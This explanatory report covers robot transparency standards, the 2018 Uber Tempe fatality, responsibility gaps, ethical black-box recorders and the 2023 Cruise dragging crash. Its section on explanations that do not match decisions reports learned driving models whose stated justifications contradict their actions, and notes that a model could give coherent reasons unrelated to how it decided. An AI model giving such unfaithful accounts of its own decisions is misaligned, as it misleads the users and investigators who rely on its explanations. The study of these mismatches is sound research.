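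Controllability is largely missing too. In *AI Watch*, written for the European Commission's research service, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) examined a draft of the standard. They found that it covered well what users need in order to understand and monitor a system, but covered less of how users can intervene in its operation. The woman may learn why the robot is blocking her way to the bathroom but still have no way to move it.

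### Explanations that do not match the decision

The R5's display was trustworthy because it showed the plan that was controlling the robot. A learned model's stated reasons for an action can have little to do with how it chose that action. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a version of this problem, the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap", as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. For example, the care robot might write "I am bringing your morning tablets" while carrying the evening ones.

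*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) measured such mismatches in driving models that write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before producing a path. An AI judge checked five links, such as whether the justification fitted the scene and whether the path carried out the manoeuvre. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in 27.7 per cent of cases for the starting model. Training it to match human drivers' paths raised this to 43.4 per cent. Also rewarding consistency raised it to 61.4 per cent but made the path error about 4 per cent larger.

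They then edited hazards into 66 scenes. In one, with a cyclist added to the road, a model produced an explanation that called for slowing down but a plan to speed up. The model trained for consistency identified the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for an existing driving model. These numbers are too small to show that the training helped. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, so they may do better on real roads.

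Even perfect consistency would not prove that an explanation describes how a model reached its decision. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write a coherent justification but compute its path in a different way. In the study by Nigro and colleagues, the explanations that people preferred came from decision trees fitted to imitate the neural network's choices, so a helpful explanation could also describe a process that the network did not follow.

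IEEE 7001's definition of transparency excludes false or deceptive information. In practice, though, an assessor can easily confirm that a robot answers "why" questions but has no set procedure for confirming that the answers are true. Soler Garrido and colleagues doubted that the draft made clear how to assess its highest levels systematically, particularly for explanations in natural language. Winfield and colleagues reply that assessing a learned system is useful because it exposes such gaps. This helps experts, who will see the low score, but not the woman in the flat, who will hear only the robot's confident answer.

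A more practical reply is to restrict what the learned model decides. Farooq and Iqbal recommend rules or decision trees for critical ethical decisions where possible. The care robot already uses written rules for medicines, so its answer about a tablet can report the rule that applied. For falls, it could give the detector's output and state that it has no further explanation.

### Overload, misplaced trust and private data

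Explanations may also make people too trusting. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without weighing its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which was not about robots, wrong advice with explanations led participants with no prior AI experience to abandon a correct answer in 40.2 per cent of cases, compared with 32.3 per cent for those with experience. Many participants in *Who Should I Believe?* tended to follow the family healthcare robot even when they suspected a malfunction.

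Winfield and colleagues list over-confidence among the problems they faced in drafting the standard, and its levels do not solve it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* proposes making people check recommendations, for instance by asking them why one might be wrong. The care robot could have the woman read the label aloud before she takes a tablet. It should also avoid sounding like a person. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that the more human a domestic robot looked, the more people expected its explanations to refer to mental capacities. A designer might be tempted to meet that expectation by having the robot say "I was worried about you", which would fail the requirement of honesty.

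Privacy is the harder conflict for a robot in someone's home. The drafters promise that the hospital vacuum cleaner's log will hold no personal data, but a home robot's record of an old woman's falls and medicines is personal data. If the maker deleted the camera images to protect her, the robot's transparency to investigators could drop from level 2 to level 0, unless some other recording let them replay the scene. A short recording that the robot overwrites unless an accident happens might be an acceptable compromise.

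Farooq and Iqbal warn that disclosure may also reveal proprietary data or help people who want to manipulate the system. They propose giving designers technical detail and users a simple account. The five scales of IEEE 7001 also allow different disclosures to different groups. For example, a certifier can inspect source code that the maker never publishes, though the public must then rely on the certifier's competence and independence.

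### Who uses the standard

The standard's documented uses are mainly in research and policy. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) draws on it in work on how to evaluate such systems. Soler Garrido and colleagues considered whether the draft standard could support the European Union's AI law, then still under negotiation. On a scale where 1 means full coverage of a legal requirement, they gave it 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency and information to users. The last score is low partly because the draft deals mostly with explaining behaviour, while the law also prescribes what instructions for use must contain. IEEE does not name any manufacturer on the standard's page, where the text is available free.

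The 2021 edition is still current, and the catalogue entry for IEEE (2021) shows no amendments or corrections. Winfield and colleagues had hoped for more specific versions, for example for vehicles and healthcare, and said these would be a sign of success. The working group has no active projects. IEEE standards lose active status after ten years without a revision, which for this one would be around the end of 2031.

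## The Uber crash of 2018: who answers for a robot's decision

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

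Uber's records showed how the software had classified Herzberg, where it had expected her to go and why the car did not brake. That is much of what IEEE 7001 requires at level 4 of its scale for accident investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used these records to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). Investigators could therefore explain the robot's decision in detail, but it was much harder to settle who should answer for it.

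### The last six seconds

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

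| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted movement | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | None yet | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | Lidar detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | Earlier positions lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
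| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane | Earlier positions lost at each switch |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | Earlier positions lost |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering round her is no longer possible; a one-second delay begins |
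| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph |

Judging by the widths of the lanes, Herzberg walked about nine metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds. At that pace, two positions recorded a second apart would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

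The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. During that second, it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent the crash within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, but would not brake hard to make the collision less severe.

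When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Police tests found that it could slow at about 9 metres per second squared, which gives a rough stopping distance of 19.3² / (2 × 9), or about 21 metres. Full braking at that moment might just have stopped the car in time. Since brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car might instead have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed. Within the system's limits, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, so removing the delay without changing the limits would have achieved little.

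The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could also have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In the simulations, its system avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a favourable result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

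### The operator, the engineers, the company and the state

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log recorded no interaction at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said in court that she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

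The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly and are worse at noticing failures when they are rare, a problem it calls automation complacency. Uber's improvements to the software could therefore have made the operator's job harder to do well.

The engineers suppressed sudden braking because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for nothing. Other drivers had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in 18 months. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable, but found that the braking rules left too much to the operator. The failure to plan for jaywalkers is harder to defend. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its instructors used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks,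 but the software did not account for this hazard.

Managers had removed the second operator from each car in the autumn of 2017, which allowed Uber to run more cars. Cameras filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them, so managers knew that operators used their phones. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no background in that field.

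Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars. Under an order the governor had signed less than three weeks before the crash, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the cars met certain basic requirements. A company with an operator in the car, as Uber had with Vasquez, did not have to submit anything. The state had no process for verifying the statements.

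### The findings and the prosecution

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight, as contributing factors. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, added that the sequence of events "was predictable except for the exact time and place".

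These findings carry no penalty. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. In Cranefield and Oren's terms, the NTSB obtained an account and questioned the people who gave it, but left the consequences to others.

The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they asked another county's attorney to decide whether to bring charges. In her letter of 4 March, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, a notable omission in a decision about accountability. She then returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

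Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR reports. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame because it had left her without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

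Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019). It also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed and to allow for jaywalking, and it removed the one-second delay. Uber and Volvo solved the radar conflict within nine months, so the factory-fitted braking could stay on. When Uber ran the crash through a newer version of its software, the simulated car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit Herzberg.

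### Was there a responsibility gap?

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the best-known argument that sometimes nobody can fairly answer for what a machine does. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so their makers cannot predict what they will do in a particular situation.
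3. Operators often cannot supervise these machines either, because the machines work too fast or have information that the operators lack.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, then, nobody has enough control.
5. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, since simpler ones cannot do the same work. One of his examples is a robot dog that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on.

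The Uber car differed from the robot dog because engineers had chosen its one-second delay, its limits on braking and the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and the car applied all three as designed. The changing labels are closer to what Matthias had in mind, since probably nobody could have predicted their exact sequence. But Uber knew that its experimental system would misclassify things, which is why it employed operators. Knowing that labels would sometimes be wrong and having some means of limiting the harm would be enough to make the company responsible for the danger, even if it could not foresee each label.

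Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He concedes in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers, but warns that there may be no safe alternative. Uber had alternatives, including a second operator and lower speeds, and it adopted both after the crash. Vasquez also had control in Matthias's sense, because she could see the road, and braking or steering would have disengaged the system at once.

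The crash is therefore better described as several identifiable failures than as a responsibility gap. Each party relied on a safeguard that another was supposed to provide. The engineers counted on the operator, the operator apparently counted on the software, and Arizona counted on a person being in the car. Because they shared responsibility, it was easier for each to evade, but they were still responsible.

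A real responsibility gap could still arise. Suppose that Uber had kept the tracking history, left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and employed two attentive operators, and that a learned model had still made an error too late for anyone to correct. It might then be unfair to blame anyone, however terrible the result. Matthias's argument would apply to this remaining risk, but a company can't invoke it until it has taken those precautions.

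Matthias's emphasis seems to have shifted. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. This view fits the Tempe crash better than his original argument does, because Uber decided how the car would brake, who would watch it and whether anyone would check on the operator.

### Blame falling on the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and argued that people may wrongly hold someone responsible who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

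Elish, in *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, also questions whether a "human in the loop" can always overrule the automation. Shared control is more complicated in practice, particularly when something goes wrong and somebody has to answer for it. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, groups Uber's safety driver with the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft.

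Uber's driving system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but sounded no alarm until 0.2 seconds before it, too late for anyone to react. Uber had designed its emergency rules to rely on the operator, but it seldom checked whether she was paying attention. The criminal case ended with her conviction, while the company was not convicted.

Yet Vasquez was partly to blame. She could have stopped the car, she knew that the company prohibited phone use, and she was inattentive for far longer than a moment. Elish's argument is more convincing as a criticism of how the blame was divided than as a defence of Vasquez. A court could reasonably convict her without explaining why the people who relied on one fatigue-prone person as the final safeguard faced no public trial for their decisions.

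The phrase "one job" also makes the task sound easier than it was. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, even when they understand the task perfectly. Controllability has to include whether an ordinary person can stay ready to use the controls for a whole shift. After the crash, Uber introduced measures that would have been just as useful before it. The company limited each person's time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

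### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, as a standard for keeping people responsible for autonomous machines. It has two conditions. The tracking condition requires a machine to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires the machine's conduct to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. This person must understand what the machine can do and recognise that others may justifiably hold her responsible for its effects.

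Like Matthias, they draw on an account of control by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They reach a more hopeful conclusion because, in their view, control doesn't require anyone to direct the machine from moment to moment. A car can satisfy the tracking condition with no hands on the wheel, as long as it slows down for the reasons that matter to people.

Someone walking across the road is a reason to slow down, whether or not there is a crosswalk, and Arizona law required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians on any road. Uber's car did not respond properly to that reason. Its software did respond to another legitimate reason, which was to avoid needless hard braking, but it kept doing so after a collision had become unavoidable, when a gentle slowdown no longer protected anybody.

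The design was also unfair to people who cross away from crosswalks, since it put more risk on them. Herzberg crossed illegally, and signs prohibited crossing there. But a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash. Video shows her looking towards the car about a second before it hit her. Like the bus driver in Tallinn, she could not have known that the car would not stop.

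The tracing condition is harder to assess. Vasquez had training and knew her duty, but people have a limited ability to monitor automation, so it is doubtful that she could perform it reliably. The engineers presumably understood the braking rules. The head of operations was responsible for safety but lacked experience in managing it. Investigators could trace individual decisions to parts of the company, but there is little sign that anyone understood their combined danger. On that reading, the crash fails this condition too.

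A company could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by appointing a safety manager to take the blame. That manager would be only a more senior crumple zone unless they had the power to stop the tests. After the crash, Uber moved some way towards this by setting up a separate safety department under an experienced head and allowing any employee to request a suspension of testing.

### Sharing, assigning or insuring responsibility

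Lima and Cha count Sven Nyholm among the philosophers who think the responsibility gap can be closed. Nyholm argues that automated cars do not act independently, because people start, supervise and manage them, and that responsibility therefore belongs to those people. This seems right about Tempe, although it does not determine how large each person's share should be. Lima and Cha propose asking the public how it would assign responsibility and using the answers to inform both philosophy and regulation.

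Civil courts can divide responsibility by percentage. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, so the verdict does not settle who is responsible when a fully automated car crashes. Criminal cases still tend to focus on the driver. NHPR reports that prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people.

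Responsibility can also be assigned before anyone is hurt. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) treats assigning and distributing responsibility as a design requirement, and cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that the law should regulate it. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that the state have experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit. Pennsylvania already had a voluntary version, under which a company testing above 25 mph needed either two people in the front seats or one with enhanced training.

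Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, while a designated company answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour. The person can lose this immunity, for example by ignoring a request to take over. The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because she was supervising a prototype, and test operators like her can still be prosecuted.

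Insurance can compensate victims even when nobody deserves blame. Matthias gives the example of a remotely controlled Mars rover that falls into a hole through no fault of its operator, and notes that societies use taxation and insurance to spread such costs. Product liability can also make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later proposed criteria for purely legal responsibility and suggested that "quasi-responsibility", which treats a machine as responsible without claiming that it is a person, might handle the gap. But payment would have done little about Uber's braking rules unless the cost had persuaded the company to change them.

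Newer robotaxis often have no operator, as with the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, so prosecutors and investigators have no driver to focus on. The NTSB has been investigating a collision in which a Waymo car hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. The parties to the investigation are the Santa Monica police and Waymo.

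## Accident records: a proposed data recorder for robots and the Cruise crash of 2023

Investigators could explain what Uber's car did because its software had recorded it. If a care robot fails to report a fall, the family may find that no such record exists and that only the manufacturer can investigate. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, to help establish how and why the robot caused an accident. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, which introduces the research project that followed, argues that the law should require one. The word "ethical" refers to the makers' duty to fit the device, which makes no moral judgements itself.

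### What the recorder stores

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a data recorder in robots designed to interact with people. The recorder, which can be software, collects data from the robot's sensors, decision-making and motors. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with what the robot does.

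The first record identifies the robot and its manufacturer, and gives the name and contact details of a responsible person. The second tracks how much data the recorder holds. The rest describe the robot's operation and can include battery level, motor positions, touch and infrared readings, sound clips, camera images, commands, the robot's replies, and a code for each decision and the reason for it. Every record has a date, a time and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the record's contents and used to detect accidental corruption.

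The draft suggests recording motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera image every ten. Each command is logged when someone gives it. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds.

The log is mainly for accident investigators, but designers could use it to find faults. It could also help a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" However, the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which would break the rule that data flows only from the robot to the recorder.

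### Reconstructing one decision

The draft includes this sample record from a small robot with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors.

| Field | Recorded value | Explanation in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 2022:04:20, 16:40:20:000 | 20 April 2022, 4.40 pm and 20 seconds |
| Battery | 255 | Battery level |
| Left wheel | −175.54 | Wheel angle |
| Right wheel | 102.09 | Wheel angle |
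| Infrared sensors 1–5 and 8 | 0.05 each | |
| Infrared sensor 6 | 0.23 | |
| Infrared sensor 7 | 0.15 | |
| Decision | 0020: obstacle detected | Turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
| Wi-Fi | 1:255 | Connected, good signal |
| Checksum | CFA3569A | |

Suppose that a second later the robot ran into a toddler on its left. An investigator who wants to know why it turned that way would first recalculate the checksum to make sure the record is intact. She would then need the manufacturer's list of codes to interpret "0020", because each manufacturer chooses its own numbers. The stored reason, "obstacle detected", does not specify which side the obstacle was on, but sensors 6 and 7 have the highest readings, and a diagram of the robot would show that they face right. The wheel angles have opposite signs, which fits a turn on the spot, and she could compare them with the previous record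 to see how far the robot had turned.

She now knows that the robot turned left because it detected something on its right, but not what it detected, since the last camera image could be almost ten seconds old. She also can't tell why the sensors on the other side missed the toddler, who may have been too far away or too low.

She would have learned slightly more from an earlier version for a small research robot. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield suggests a decision entry that gives the action, its size and the reason, such as a left turn of 40 degrees to avoid an obstacle on the right. Such entries, in an open format, would meet much of what the upper investigator levels of IEEE 7001 require.

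The draft makes decisions an optional field, along with all sensor and motor readings, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time. Its sample record leaves out the robot's own clock, one of the few required fields. In a longer example, a command to halt and a later command to run have the same timestamp, although seven other records lie between them. This is presumably a slip, but in a real log such an error could obscure whether a user had stopped the robot before it hit someone.

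The checksum is a bigger problem because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, which anybody could recalculate after editing the record. It would catch errors caused by a failing memory chip but not tampering by the manufacturer.

Recording every two seconds is also far too infrequent for a car. A recorder at this rate would have recorded only about three moments in the last six seconds before the Tempe crash. Winfield and Jirotka expected each kind of robot to need its own standard. They concede that a recorder makes an explanation much easier to find but does not guarantee one.

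### Staged accidents with real robots

The RoboTIPS project, led from Bristol and Oxford, set out to test the recorder by staging accidents and having people investigate them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) presents the first scenario. Rose, an elderly woman, has a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her about her medicine and calls for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor. The robot is wandering about and has not called for help.

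The chapter also describes an imagined investigation. According to the log, the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the sensors in Rose's flat, and its own camera and navigation sensors were producing errors. The log contains no record of a fall, but it does include several spoken requests from the robot for help with the connection, which Rose probably did not understand.

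Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, and she was not wearing her alarm bracelet. The cleaner says she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week, as the housing complex requires, and the investigators conclude that this had almost certainly damaged the sensors. The log alone would have shown that the sensors were failing, but not why. The investigators find that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Among other things, they recommend adding a backup connection through the mobile network and no longer disinfecting the robot.

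Winfield and his co-authors invented the accident and all the evidence, so the example only illustrates the method. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot that April in which five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the resident, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the housing complex. All five were men, so the character Rose was renamed Ross. Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, moved around the flat. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole scenario. Two researchers from Oxford, who knew nothing about the scenario beforehand, then inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log.

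The team staged the full version in July 2022 with five volunteers and two new investigators, one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. According to RoboTIPS, they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, as the pilot's investigators had. Winfield withheld the pilot's findings so as not to spoil the repeat. The project later promised a full report of the July investigation, but no title in RoboTIPS's *publications and useful links* matches it. Outsiders therefore cannot check the organisers' claim that the investigators succeeded, or see how much the log helped them.

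*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence that witnesses' accounts need to be supplemented by a log. In November 2020, the researchers took 22 people through the Rose scenario online, using drawings and a narrator. Each played the neighbour and heard the robot say that it could not connect to the internet. Straight afterwards, an interviewer asked what they had seen and done. Several did not mention that the robot had spoken to them or moved closer, even when she prompted them. A drawing is easier to forget than a robot in the room, but real witnesses have to remember for much longer than a few minutes.

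The project published detailed results for a different accident, which it staged in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the accident, which involved a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things. "Paul", a warehouse worker in the suit, scuffles with his supervisor, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul used the suit's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then carries on alone against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. The recorder stored 12 values every second. Six of them came from sensors that detect the wearer's muscle activity and from control signals based on those sensor readings.

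The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which suggests that he had not. But a genuine fault that day had prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle data, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion.

The investigators were much more confident about the box. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, and they concluded from this that the suit had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had planned the power cut. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but it recommends a regular "heartbeat" record to confirm that the robot is on and working, since zeros could also mean that the recorder has failed. The zeros do seem ambiguous, because without a heartbeat the investigators needed Paul's account that the suit had stopped responding.

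The investigators also found the raw data hard to read and wanted software that could play it back. In hindsight, they would have examined the log before interviewing anyone, to ask better questions, but they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the project's framework for such investigations, and investigators without that background might have found the log even harder to read.

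### The Cruise crash

The RoboTIPS investigators received the log as a matter of course, but after a real accident the company that operates the robot usually has it and may not want to share it. In 2018, Winfield and Jack Stilgoe argued in The Guardian that self-driving car companies should not be allowed to investigate their own crashes.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late to avoid hitting her, then stopped. The Nissan's driver fled.

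Cruise commissioned two reports and published them in January 2024. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the car and found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over and clear the road after a side impact, so the taxi drove off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The taxi had no driver, so nobody could overrule the software in time. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software did not identify them as belonging to a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

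Cruise had a very good record of all this, including video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which wrote the other report, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Those officials included staff from the city mayor's office, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Cruise's staff planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, and they did not mention the dragging. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Journalists saw a shorter clip that ended before the car moved off again.

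The DMV said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. The DMV asked for the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

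| Date | Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---:|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise reported or failed to report rather than how the car drove. The last was part of an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting the false report and prosecutors deferred the criminal case.

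Quinn Emanuel's report had been less harsh. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and a hostile attitude towards government. Cruise paid for the report, but it was still critical of the company. The chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than the fines, which were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion the company had cost General Motors.

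A better recorder would not have changed much in the Cruise case. Cruise had the facts within hours, and they led to consequences because a regulator could demand the footage and take away the company's permits. This supports the view that a record produces accountability only if someone outside the organization that holds it can insist on seeing it.

The DMV had the power to demand the full footage on 3 October, but it went ten days without it because it did not know there was more to ask for. It might have waited longer if the other agency had not mentioned the dragging. A regulator in this position needs to receive the raw record routinely, before the company decides which parts to discuss, and needs staff who will watch the whole video.

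### What robotaxi companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. At the time of the Cruise crash, a company had to send a first report of a serious crash within one day and an update after ten. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days. The five-day deadline applies to crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

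A five-day reporting deadline may give a company time to get its facts right, but it also leaves a possibly dangerous fleet on the road for longer. Companies have to file a form, but they don't have to hand over the log unless NHTSA asks for it. They can also ask the agency to keep their description of the crash confidential, as Tesla has done for its robotaxis. Cruise should have reported the dragging in that description.

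California law requires automated cars to have a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. This would have covered the Nissan's impact and the taxi's approach. The law sets no minimum for the period after a collision, which is when the taxi dragged the woman.

Since July 2026, police in California have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a car with nobody at the wheel breaks a traffic law. Previously they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV, so the DMV can learn of dangerous driving before anyone gets hurt.

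### Delivery, care and humanoid robots

NHTSA's order applies to motor vehicles on public roads, so it covers a driverless delivery van but not a small robot on the pavement. A city can require reports as a condition of a permit, but no federal rule requires them for pavement robots. In a 2020 chapter, Winfield and colleagues mention a security robot that bruised a child's leg in a shopping centre, an accident they knew about only because a national newspaper had reported it.

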